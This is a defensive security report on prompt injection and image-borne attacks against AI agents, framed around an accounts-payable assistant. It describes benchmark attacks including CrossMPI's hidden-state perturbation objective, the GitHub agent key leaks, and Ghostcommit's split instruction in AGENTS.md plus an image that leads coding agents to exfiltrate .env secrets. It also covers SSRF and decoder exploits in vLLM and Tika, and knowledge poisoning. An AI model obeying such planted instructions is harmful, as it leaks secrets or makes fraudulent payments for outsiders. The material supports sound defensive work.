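An accounts-payable assistant could be in a similar position if it processes new emails automatically, without a clerk's request. The outsider would then write both the message and the attachment, and the system prompt would be the only other source of instructions.

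### Three other attacks and what they assume

In VPI-Bench, a frequent source of alarming figures, some agents attempted the malicious task in 100% of cases. Cao and colleagues built working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client, and planted visible instructions in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. Across the 306 test cases, the attacker knew nothing about the user's request or the agent and did not search for more effective attacks. The tests assume that no one is watching the screen, since a person would easily spot the instructions.

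The 100% figures are weak evidence about text in images. They come from agents that operate only a web browser, and these agents could also read the planted instructions as text in the pages' HTML. One of them ran on DeepSeek-V3, a model that takes no images, and it attempted every malicious task on the shopping, travel and news sites.

Anthropic's computer-use agents, which work from screenshots, are a better guide. Claude Sonnet 3.7's rate of completing the malicious task ranged from 16.7% on the news site to 46.2% on Messenger. Claude Sonnet 3.5's ranged from 0% to 51.3% on the same two sites. The malicious message's timing, early or late in the agent's work, made little difference overall.

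Chen and colleagues copied this style of instruction for their "ordinary language" attack. It never extracted private data from the three commercial models, and its best tool-call rate was 18%. Those models are newer, but the user's task was also less related to the attack and the success test was stricter, so the drop can't be attributed to better models alone.

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) revived the approach of computing pixel changes on open models. In one of its tests, the user asks whether a photograph shows any cutlery. The attacker wants the model to respond as if the user had asked what animal is in the picture, and to answer that it is a sheep.

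Their method, CrossMPI, works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It picks out the layers where the question and the image seem to come together. To find them, the researchers changed the wording of a question and then its meaning, and looked for layers that reacted only to a change of meaning. In one model these were layers 13 to 15. The search then looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that brings the hidden states in those layers close to the ones produced by the attacker's preferred question and image:

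$$L_{fuse} = \sum_{l} \big\| H^{(l)}(x^T,\, x^I + \delta) - H^{(l)}(\tilde{x}^T,\, \tilde{x}^I) \big\|^2$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, $x^T$ and $x^I$ are the user's real question and image, and $\tilde{x}^T$ and $\tilde{x}^I$ are the attacker's. The full objective also rewards the attacker's chosen answer and penalises fine-grained noise to make the changes harder to see.

CrossMPI succeeded in 66.36% of cases, averaged over six open models and three sets of images. Its success rate was only 12.75% to 29.41% on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six, although the images were computed on that model's direct predecessor. The choice of layers made little difference in the paper's own comparison, though the paper presents it as a central discovery. On one target, the success rate was 90.16% with the middle layers, 89.20% with the earliest and 87.25% with the last.

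The attacker also has to know the user's exact question, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The attack aims to change the model's answer and doesn't involve a tool call. The method could matter to a company that runs an open model on its own servers and asks it the same question about every image, but it is poor evidence that an outsider could make GPT-5.5 draft a payment.

Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker the most power in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*. Their attack, CrossInject, alters the image, plants an instruction in a document or web page that the agent retrieves, and rewrites the user's own command. They tested it on a recipe assistant and a poetry assistant, each running on two small open models, and tried to make the assistants do unrelated language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence.

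The headline rates don't apply to the accounts-payable assistant, because the outsider who sends the invoice can't write the clerk's command. The breakdown of the sentiment task is more useful. Averaged over the four combinations of assistant and model, the planted document alone succeeded 49% of the time. Adding the altered image raised that to 71%, and adding the rewritten command raised it to 90%. An image attack without any planted text had a 0% success rate throughout, so on these models the image could strengthen a text instruction but not replace it.

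| Test | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-After-Me, main test | One line on the image | The user's question and the target's replies | An exact tool call, or a secret in the reply |
| Repeat-After-Me, OpenClaw | A chat message and an image | The simulated agent's replies | An exact call that overwrites a file, with no other output |
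| VPI-Bench | Visible text on a page, also present in the HTML | Nothing about the user or the agent | A completed malicious task, as judged by three models |
| CrossMPI | Faint changes to the pixels | The exact question and the internals of similar open models | The answer to a different question |
| CrossInject | The image, a retrieved document and the user's command | Roughly what the agent is for | An unrelated language task |

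The outsider with the 4,800-euro invoice is most like the attacker in Chen and colleagues' transfer tests, who can test the attack on the right model beforehand but doesn't know how the clerk will word the request. The rates from those tests, 30% on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, are therefore better starting points than the main results. They could be too low, because the clerk has asked for a payment, or too high, if the harness delivers the invoice as a tool result.

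### What developers publish

Some developers report injection rates in a system card, which describes a new model's tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes one benchmark for indirect prompt injection from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases when they had 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

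VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 as a browser agent with extended reasoning on. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the model alone and 0.5% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, apparently with such safeguards on. If each scenario counts as one trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.8%.

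According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports only on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. Attacks the developer already knows are an easier test than attacks that an adversary keeps revising.

An attacker's chance of success can depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat also reported Anthropic's results for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The scenarios must therefore differ widely, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and failing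 all 200 times in others, so a company can't work out its own exposure from the single-attempt rate.

None of these figures measures instructions carried by an image alone. The figure for the graphical interface probably comes closest, because such agents usually work from screenshots. A low attack success rate for text does not reliably indicate a low rate for images. In the OpenClaw simulation, every text-only attack on GPT-5.5 failed, but attacks succeeded in 90% of cases once the attacker added a picture.

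## Which retrieval points can an attacker write to?

All of these attacks work only if the attacker's content reaches the model's input. A company can find the ways into its own workflow by listing its retrieval points. This inventory has a row for each source of content, rather than for each file type as in the capability map, because the same PDF is riskier in a public mailbox than in a folder that only two employees can edit.

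To find the rows, the harness's owner reads its configuration and the logs of a normal week, and lists every source from which text or an image entered the model's input. Then the owner answers six questions about each source:

- Who can write there?
- Does the workflow fetch the content automatically?
- Which checks see the pixels?
- What else is in the model's context?
- Which tools can the model call?
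- Does the content persist?

### Answering the questions

Identifying who can write to a retrieval point requires a stricter test than naming the system's owner. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, counts content as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can cause it to display differently. The time on a forum post counts, because the poster chose when to post, but the word "created" printed before it doesn't. In the inventory, the company takes the operator's place, so the suppliers' pages in the contract collection remain untrusted.

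The test also catches content that could hardly hold an instruction, such as a count of open issues. Seip and colleagues accept this because the test gives reproducible answers, whereas people may disagree about what an attacker could fit into a field. They also treat all content as untrusted until a rule classifies it as trusted. Distrusting safe content only makes the agent less useful, which is better than letting an attack in. Doubtful rows in the inventory should also be treated as untrusted.

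Their threat model leaves out attackers who break into a trusted source. An accounts department can't ignore that case as easily, because a criminal who takes over a supplier's mailbox can send email from the supplier's real address.

When an agent fetches content automatically, an attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to retrieve it. On the code-hosting site GitHub, outsiders propose changes to a project by opening a pull request. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University attacked three agents on GitHub. Anthropic's security-review agent started whenever someone opened a pull request, and it copied the request's title into its prompt. A malicious title made it run commands and post its own access keys in a comment.

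The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent worked only after someone assigned it an issue. The attacker's instruction was in a part of the issue hidden from readers, so the person assigning it had no reason to refuse. Requiring manual approval protects a workflow only if the person approving can see what the model will read.

The owner can answer the question about pixels by reusing the capability map's columns for the clerk and the text scanner. A filter that reads only text does not count as screening images.

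The rest of the context determines which secrets the model could leak and whether it has anything to check the attacker's content against. Zscaler tested 26 models on a fake website for DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. When the input also included the real site's content, none of the models accepted the fake. Only GPT-5.4 accepted it when the input included other web sources but not the real site, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake page was the only source. One model out of 26 is weak evidence in each case. Still, the accounts-payable assistant can similarly catch a false account number only if its context includes a genuine contract page to compare it with.

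The list of tools should include every tool the model can call while the content remains in its input. An agent may read an invoice in one step and draft the payment three steps later, with the invoice still in the conversation. If the agent stores the content in a note or record, the problem can recur in later conversations, when nobody remembers where the note or record came from.

The table gives starting answers for ten common retrieval points. Permissions vary, so the owner should check each entry.

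| Retrieval point | Who can usually write there | What usually starts the fetch | How long the content stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Whoever made the file, who is often not the user | The user | The conversation, unless the harness saves the file |
| Email attachments | Anyone who knows the address | A user's request, or the email's arrival | As long as the mailbox keeps them |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and sometimes its visitors | The agent's search or a link | Until the owner changes the page |
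| Linked images | Whoever controls the server they sit on | Loading the page or email that links to them | The server's owner can swap them at any time |
| Code repositories | Maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they merge | A coding task, or a new pull request | Until someone removes the file |
| Shared drives | Everyone with editing rights, including guests | A search | Often years |
| Chat channels | Every member, and strangers if the channel is public | A new message | As long as the history |
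| Tool results | Anyone who can write to the data behind the tool | The agent's own call | The conversation |
| Agent memory | The agent, using whatever it has read | The start of a task | Until someone deletes it |
| Outputs of other agents | Anyone whose content those agents read | A handover between agents | Depends on where the harness stores them |

The last three rows are easy to misjudge because company software produces the content. A mailbox tool belongs to the company, but its results contain strangers' emails. A summary by a second agent can repeat an instruction from the page it summarises, and an agent can copy that instruction into its memory. Chen and colleagues attacked the simulated OpenClaw agent through its memory, overwriting files that the agent loads every time it starts.

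The name on a chat message doesn't prove who wrote its content, either. In one test by Seip and colleagues, a reply from an apparent coworker presented a malicious instruction as something the agent had to do before it could finish its task.

### Second-order retrieval

A source can be off limits to outsiders and still let an attack in, if its content leads the workflow to fetch something else. In second-order retrieval, a trusted file points to an untrusted one. The inventory therefore needs to record where each source can send the workflow. If $W(q)$ is the set of people who can write to source $q$, the people who can influence what the workflow reads when it starts from source $p$ are

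$$W^*(p) = \bigcup_{q \,\in\, R(p)} W(q)$$

where $R(p)$ contains $p$ and every source the workflow can reach from it by following links, file references or commands. Suppose only the legal department can edit a purchasing guide, but the guide links to a supplier's online price list. If the assistant follows the link, $W^*$ for the guide includes the supplier and whoever else can change that page.

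Reviewing the first file retrieved may not reveal an attack. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network, which built a repository with normal-looking setup instructions and no malicious code. A software package in the repository was designed to fail on first use and show an error message recommending an initialisation command. That command looked up a record on a server the attacker controlled and ran its contents, which gave the attacker control of the developer's machine with the developer's privileges.

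The attacker wrote both the repository and the remote record, so this wasn't a fully trusted source, but a reviewer who read every file in the repository would have found no payload. The coding agent didn't read the payload either. It ran a command that fetched and executed the payload, so a filter on the model's input would not have caught it. The researchers recommend that coding agents show what a command will execute.

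A remote file can change after an employee reviews the page that links to it. An image may show a company logo when the employee approves the page and contain an instruction a week later. A company can prevent this by storing the approved copy and giving the model only that copy. An attacker can also use a remote file to attack the software that fetches and decodes it.

### Ghostcommit

In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack that hides the second half of such a chain in an image. The researchers began with a pull request with a plain-text instruction to leak a project's secrets. AI code reviewers such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit caught it immediately and rated it high severity, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*.

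The researchers then split the instruction in two. They put the first part in `AGENTS.md`, a file where a project records its conventions for coding agents. This part told agents to derive a constant for the software build from a PNG image in the documentation folder. The image contained the second part, an instruction to read the secrets. The text now looked like an odd but harmless convention. Only the image described the theft, and a person reviewing the code changes may well skip an image in the documentation.

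After someone merges the pull request, the attack starts when a developer gives a coding agent an ordinary task. The agent loads the convention file, opens the picture and reads `.env`, a file where projects often keep passwords and access keys. It then writes these secrets into the source code in disguised form. If the developer publishes that code, the attacker can collect the secrets from the repository.

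The attack works only if someone merges the change. ThreatCluster's *Ghostcommit Attack Exploits AI Reviewers to Steal Secrets* (2026) cites a survey in which 73% of merged pull requests in active repositories had no substantive review by a person or a bot. This figure is second-hand and depends on what counted as substantive. It may also include many changes by a project's own maintainers, who probably get less scrutiny than strangers. It makes careless merging plausible, but it doesn't measure the chance that a stranger's pull request is merged.

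The outcome varied with the coding tool. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet, running in Cursor and Antigravity, read the picture and recorded the secrets. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the same model read the same convention but refused, saying that leaking secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried.

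Malwarebytes gives no success rates, so the difference could be smaller than it sounds. The result also doesn't show that Claude Code would block other wordings. The protection still depended on the model refusing, and an attacker could revise the image and try again. But the result does show why an inventory should name the harness as well as the model, because the harness determines which convention files load automatically, which files the agent can open and what warnings surround them.

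Asking the six questions would have exposed the problem before any attack. Anyone could propose a change to the convention file, and agents loaded the merged version automatically. Reviewers checked text, the agent could access the secrets, it could read and write files, and the planted files stayed until someone removed them. Blocking the agent's access to `.env` would have protected the secrets even if every reviewer had missed the picture.

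An accounts department could create the same weakness without writing any code. Suppose its payment procedure, a trusted document on a shared drive, tells staff to take bank details from the supplier's latest payment form. An assistant that follows the procedure will open a form written by the supplier or someone posing as the supplier.

### How common are injections on the web?

The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They then manually reviewed the matches, many of which were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Of the 15,387 injections in the final total, 12,075 came from the crawl. The researchers found the other 3,312 by searching for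 suspicious phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The paper's abstract incorrectly attributes all 15,387 to the 1.2 billion addresses.

Only the crawl can give a rate. It found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. This is a lower bound for text, because the search would miss unfamiliar wording, most other languages and sites that show an injection only to AI agents. The study didn't examine images, so it can't show how common visual prompt injections are. About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as HTML comments and HTTP headers, so an agent that works only from screenshots would never see them.

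Site operators planted 80.6% of the injections in the crawl, often to disrupt or detect bots. Third parties posting material such as job listings planted 17.6%, and visitors writing comments planted 1.8%. These shares understate visitors' importance because one operator can put the same line on thousands of pages. Visitors' injections appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts (28%). For the inventory, this means that outsiders can write to even a reputable site if it has a comment section.

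Few of the injections resembled fraud against a company. In the combined collection, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the model's work, usually by making it produce nonsense, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. The researchers' categories don't include payments. Of the affected pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained the injection at that time.

Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received a page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The researchers suggest that plain text removes signs that an instruction was hidden. The test involved no tools, so it gives little evidence of what an agent would go on to do.

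The payment scam that tricked four of the 26 models Zscaler tested is closer to the accounts-payable case. Zscaler found both this scam and the fake DeBank site in real use, and Infosecurity Magazine reported them on 6 July 2026. The scammers filled their page with search terms for a fake programming library so that an agent looking for help would find it on its own. They also used a second-order route, with ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites. Zscaler describes hidden text and metadata, not instructions in images, and doesn't estimate how common such sites are. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam requested, so those payments aren't evidence that an agent outside the tests paid.

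The web evidence therefore suggests that a randomly chosen page is unlikely to contain an attack on the assistant, but it gives less assurance about a page an outsider chose for the assistant to read.

### Ranking the accounts-payable assistant's retrieval points

A simple way to rank the retrieval points is to sort them first by how easily an outsider can get content through them into the model's input, then by the harm that could follow, and then by how long the content lasts. Multiplying scores for the six answers would be more complicated and would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

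Two of the questions don't affect the order here, because everything the assistant reads ends up in one input, and the assistant can see the contracts and use the payment and email tools while processing it. Those questions would matter if the company split the work between models with different tools.

| Rank | Retrieval point | Who can write there | What starts the fetch | Who sees the pixels first | How long it stays |
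|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attached invoices | Anyone who knows the address | Every invoice task | The clerk, at screen size | As long as the mailbox keeps them |
| 2 | Email text and file names | The same people | Every invoice task | The clerk, though hidden text can escape her | The same |
| 3 | Contract collection | Suppliers, through the pages they draft | A search for every invoice | Whoever filed the page, if they looked | Years |
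| 4 | Supplier records | Staff, and the assistant when it copies from invoices | A lookup of the supplier | Usually nobody | Until someone corrects them |
| 5 | Suppliers' websites and their images | The supplier, its web staff and sometimes visitors | A detail that needs checking | Usually nobody | The owner can change them at any time |
| 6 | Uploaded photos of paper invoices | Whoever posted the invoice | The clerk | The clerk | The conversation, unless someone files them |

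Attached invoices rank first because a stranger needs only an email address to put an image in front of a model that can draft payments. The email text ranks just below them because an ordinary text filter can read all of it. But the same outsider writes both, and Chen and colleagues' OpenClaw test showed that a message and an image can work much better in combination, so the company should assess the email and its attachments together.

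A false page in the contract collection could do more harm than a false invoice, because the assistant checks every invoice from the supplier against that page. The collection ranks third only because an outsider must first get a page filed. If the company files incoming attachments there automatically, the collection should rank first. Supplier records are harder to reach, because an outsider must get a false detail past the assistant before it can mislead anyone.

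The websites rank low if the assistant takes the web address from the company's own supplier list, because an attacker then has to compromise a particular site or find a page there that accepts comments. If the assistant takes the address from the invoice, the attacker can choose the page and leave a detail out of the invoice so that the assistant looks for it there. The website then belongs with the invoice at the top of the ranking.

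## What can go wrong before the model sees the file?

Before the model reads an invoice, ordinary programs have to download the file, decode it and extract its text. A flaw in one of those programs can let an outsider into the company's network without fooling the model. Such flaws are older than VLMs, but a workflow that accepts outside files exposes these programs to whatever strangers send.

Most of the examples below come from vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on a company's own servers. vLLM can download and decode images itself. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

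### Server-side request forgery

Some suppliers email a link to an invoice instead of attaching it. Suppose the harness takes the image address from the email and passes it to a model server inside the company's network. An outsider can then reach systems that aren't open to the internet:

1. The outsider sends an email in which the invoice link points to an internal address, such as another server on the company's network.
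2. The harness passes the address on, and the model server requests it as it would request any image.
3. The internal system receives a request from a machine on its own network. It may not ask for a password, because its owner assumed that outsiders couldn't connect to it.
4. The model server tries to decode the response as an image and usually fails, but the request may already have changed something. Anyone who can see the error message or time the response can also learn which internal systems exist.

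Security engineers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF). OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes an SSRF flaw in vLLM, CVE-2025-6242. In one of its examples, the forged request makes an internal service report false figures for a model's memory use, which could cause the cluster to scale incorrectly or shut down.

On cloud servers, an attacker might target the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which can issue temporary credentials to the machine that requests them. vLLM's security guide, *Security*, lists this service among the possible targets. Cloud providers often require a special header that an image download wouldn't send, but some older configurations don't require it.

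The danger depends on which system downloads the file. If the harness sends the link to an outside provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the provider's servers make the request from outside the company's network. The company's systems are at risk when the company runs its own model server or its harness downloads files.

### Why checking the address once fails

vLLM's fix for CVE-2025-6242 lets the operator list the domains from which the server may download media. Upgrading is therefore not enough, because the operator also has to set the list.

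Even a correct list of approved sites can fail if one of them redirects the request to another address. Many websites have pages that forward visitors to any address included in the link, and an attacker can use such a page on an approved site. vLLM has a setting that turns redirects off, and its guide suggests using it.

Other systems look up a host name's IP address and refuse the download if the address is internal. But an attacker who controls the domain can return a public address for the check and an internal one when the system looks up the name again for the download. This attack is called DNS rebinding. A list of approved domains prevents it only if the attacker controls none of them.

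The check and the download can also interpret the same address differently. vLLM checked the host name with one Python library and downloaded the file with another. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) explains that the two libraries handle backslashes differently, so an attacker could write an address that passed the check but led to a different host. OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) dates the vulnerability to 27 January 2026.

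The developers then switched the check to the parser that the download library used, but vLLM's asynchronous download function relied on a third library. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) gives an example address made up of an approved host, a backslash, an @ sign and a hostile host. The check accepted the approved host and treated the rest as a path, but the download function treated the approved host as a user name and connected to the hostile one.

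Some parts of vLLM didn't use the protected download function. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34753* (2026), anyone who controlled a batch job's input file could make the server request arbitrary web addresses. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) described an image loader for one model that bypassed both the domain list and the limits on local file access, so an attacker could also read files on the server.

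These are five fetching flaws in less than a year, and four came after the developers had introduced the domain list. A check inside the application protects only the code that calls it, and only if it parses the address exactly as the download code does. A firewall that blocks the downloading machine from every internal address works regardless of how any library parses a backslash.

### Files that attack the decoder

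An image decoder reads from the file how much data to expect and how to unpack it. If the decoder reserves too little memory and doesn't check that the data fits, a malicious file can make it write past the end of the reserved block. An attacker who controls what the decoder writes there may be able to run their own code on the machine.

The best-known case is CVE-2023-4863, a 2023 flaw in libwebp, the standard library for the WebP image format. WebP compresses data by giving common values short codes, and the decoder builds tables to look those codes up. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-5129*, a duplicate entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the decoder reserved memory based on codes of up to 8 bits, but the format allows codes of up to 15 bits, which need additional tables. A crafted file could make those tables overflow the reserved memory.

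Google warned that attackers were already exploiting the libwebp flaw, according to RustSec, a database of flaws in software written in the Rust language. Updating the operating system's copy of libwebp didn't fix every program, because many included their own copy. The copy in the source code of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, needed a separate patch.

A more recent attack on vLLM combined two faults. Operating systems load programs at random memory addresses so that attackers can't predict where code and data are. But when vLLM received an invalid image, it returned the image library's error message, which contained a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that this leak reduced the attacker's guesses from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then use an overflow in a JPEG 2000 image decoder to run code on the server.

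GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes an attack in which someone sends a malicious video address to a vLLM server running a video model. A default vLLM installation requires no password, and the attack also worked on servers with an access key. A key may not help because, according to vLLM's guide, it protects only some of the server's functions, and another function gives access to the same models without it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because the attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user.

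An outsider who only emails invoices normally wouldn't see the error message, so the full attack mainly threatens servers that respond to outsiders directly. The accounts department can also disable video. Banning JPEG 2000 uploads would help less than it seems, because PDFs can contain images in that format and PDF software may need to decode them.

### Documents that open other files

XML, a text format for structured data, lets a document define an abbreviation, called an external entity, whose full content is in a separate file or at a web address. A parser that supports external entities opens that file or address and inserts what it finds, so a stranger's document can make the parser read the company's files.

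PDFs can contain XML forms in a format called XFA. Allison (2025) announced in *CVE-2025-66516* that a crafted XFA form could exploit Apache Tika, an open-source toolkit that extracts text from many types of file. Search indexing systems use Tika heavily, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical XML External Entity (XXE) Vulnerability Found in Apache Tika* (2025). A company might therefore run it on every page it adds to a contract collection.

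If the accounts-payable workflow used a vulnerable version, a malicious invoice could copy a password file from the server into the invoice's extracted text. The outsider would still need a way to read that text. But the entity could also point to an internal web address, so a PDF attachment could carry out an SSRF attack even if the email contained no links.

Companies can easily upgrade the wrong module. An earlier notice, CVE-2025-54988, named only Tika's PDF module, although the flaw was in the core module. OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* warns that anyone who upgraded the PDF module but not the core is still vulnerable.

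### Small files that use up memory

An attacker can also shut the workflow down with a small file that becomes enormous when a program decodes it. An image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels, at four bytes per pixel, needs

$$30{,}000 \times 30{,}000 \times 4 = 3{,}600{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes} = 3.6 \text{ GB}$$

If every pixel is white, the file can be as small as about 110 kilobytes, because PNG compresses repeated values well. A 10-megabyte attachment limit would let it through. The intake software should instead read the dimensions from the start of the file and reject the image before decoding it if they exceed a set limit. A limit of 40 million pixels would allow an A4 page scanned at 600 dots per inch and need at most 160 megabytes for one decoded copy. A lower limit would also restrict the resizing attacks that depend on large images.

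vLLM had the same problem with sound. It limited audio uploads to 25 megabytes, but Corgea's *vLLM* reports that a file of that size could expand to about 14.9 gigabytes. Video had a limit of 32 frames by default, but one way of submitting frames ignored it, according to NixOS's *vLLM Affected by Denial of Service via Unbounded Frame Count*. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026) appears to describe the same flaw but gives a different range of affected versions, so a company should check more than one database before deciding that its version is safe.

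OSV's *PYSEC-2026-143* (2026) describes how a crafted single-pixel image crashed vLLM servers running models with the Idefics3 vision design. The intake software therefore needs to enforce a minimum image size as well as a maximum.

### Affected versions

| Flaw | Problem | Affected versions | First fixed version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6242 | vLLM downloads from any host | 0.5.0 to 0.10.2 | 0.11.0, with a domain list set | OSV |
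| CVE-2026-24779 | vLLM's check and download read addresses differently | Before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-25960 | The same problem in asynchronous downloads | 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 | 0.17.0 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-34753 | vLLM's batch jobs request arbitrary addresses | 0.16.0 to before 0.19.0 | 0.19.0 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-73560 | One model's loader skips vLLM's checks | Before 0.26.0 | 0.26.0 | OSV |
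| CVE-2026-22778 | A leaked address and a decoder flaw let attackers run code | vLLM 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 | NVD |
| CVE-2026-34755 | vLLM accepts unlimited video frames | 0.7.0 to before 0.19.0 | 0.19.0 | NixOS |
| CVE-2026-22773 | A one-pixel image crashes vLLM | 0.6.4 to before 0.12.0 | 0.12.0 | OSV |
| CVE-2025-66516 | A PDF form makes Tika open other files | Tika core 1.13 to 3.2.1 | Tika core 3.2.2 | Allison, OSV |
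| CVE-2023-4863 | A WebP image overflows memory | libwebp 0.5.0 to before 1.3.2 | 1.3.2 | RustSec, Snyk |

The libwebp range comes from Snyk's *Heap-based Buffer Overflow Affecting webmproject/libwebp package* (2023). vLLM 0.26.0 is the earliest release with all the vLLM fixes in the table. The entry for CVE-2026-25960 does not list 0.14.1 or 0.15.0, but it describes a bypass of a fix included in 0.14.1, so companies on those versions should upgrade too.

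### The intake service

Upgrades fix only known flaws. A company can limit the damage from unknown ones by sending every outside file through an intake service before it reaches the model or the contract collection.

The service first uses a separate program that only downloads files. This program has no passwords, access keys or cloud permissions, and the firewall lets it connect to the public internet but not to internal systems or the metadata service. If an attacker tricks it into requesting an internal address, the connection fails. Email attachments skip the download but go through all the later steps.

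The downloader accepts only ordinary web addresses, which rules out links to local files. It looks up the host name once, rejects internal IP addresses and connects to the IP address it checked, so the domain's owner can't switch addresses between the check and the connection. It repeats this procedure after each redirect, or refuses redirects if suppliers don't need them.

Size limits apply next. The downloader counts bytes as they arrive and stops at a fixed size or time limit, because a server can misstate a file's length or send the file very slowly. The intake service then checks the number of pixels, frames and pages. A PDF page needs a pixel limit too, since its declared dimensions determine the size of the rendered image. A limit of 100 pages would prevent an outsider from adding so many pages to an invoice that Claude's document upload stops reading its page images.

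The service decodes images, renders PDFs and extracts text in an isolated process with no network connection, no access to other files and a fixed amount of memory. It discards the process after each file. If a malicious image takes control of the decoder, the attacker can reach only the file they supplied, unless they also break the isolation. An XML external entity likewise can't read company files or connect to the network. When decoding fails, the service returns a fixed message such as "unreadable file", because the decoder's error might reveal a memory address.

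The isolated process then saves the decoded picture in a plain format, such as PNG without metadata, and renders each PDF page as a separate picture, so the model server never has to decode the untrusted original file. The harness sends the model the picture itself rather than a link, so the model server doesn't need permission to download anything.

The conversion has to determine how the picture will look to both the model and the clerk. According to a GitLab advisory for vLLM (2026), the model received some images in a different orientation from the one people saw, transparent areas became visible, and the software loaded only the first frame of an animated image. The intake service should rotate the picture as its metadata specifies, place transparent areas on a white background and reject animations. The clerk should see this converted picture, not the original.

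Finally, the service records where the file came from. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, for both the original and the converted copy. The hash should cover the complete file. vLLM once hashed an image's pixel values without its dimensions, so a 30 by 100 pixel image could have the same hash as a 100 by 30 one, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026010788* (2026).

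For the 4,800-euro invoice, the origin record would include the mailbox, the sender's address, the time of arrival, both hashes and the versions of the software that converted the file. For a download, it would also include the requested URL, every redirect and the server's IP address. The record has to stay with the file and with anything the workflow extracts from it, such as a bank account number.

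The invoice can pass all these steps and still contain a prompt injection. A legible line of text at the top of the page doesn't make the file malformed, and converting the page to PNG preserves the line. The origin record should therefore still mark the converted copy as untrusted.

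## How can one planted image corrupt a searchable document collection?

In knowledge poisoning, an attacker plants items in a collection, such as a false page among the contracts, so that questions the attacker has chosen get false answers. The intake service doesn't prevent this, because a page with the wrong account number can still be a well-formed image.

### How the search ranks images

The retriever is the software that searches the collection. It compares the question with each stored item through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity:

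$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two embeddings, and the result is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, describe two common designs. In caption-based retrieval, a VLM writes a caption $c_i$ for each stored image $I_i$, and the retriever compares the question $q$ with the captions. In shared-embedding retrieval, a text encoder $E_t$ and an image encoder $E_v$ place questions and pictures in one space, so the retriever can compare them directly. The scores are

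$$S_{caption}(q, I_i) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),\, E_t(c_i)\big) \qquad S_{shared}(q, I_i) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),\, E_v(I_i)\big)$$

The retriever then returns the $k$ items with the highest scores. Both designs that Liang and colleagues tested use the captions for the search but pass only the pictures to the answering model.

Suppose the assistant looks up a supplier's bank details, and someone has filed a copy of the contract's payment page with the account number changed. The scores below are invented.

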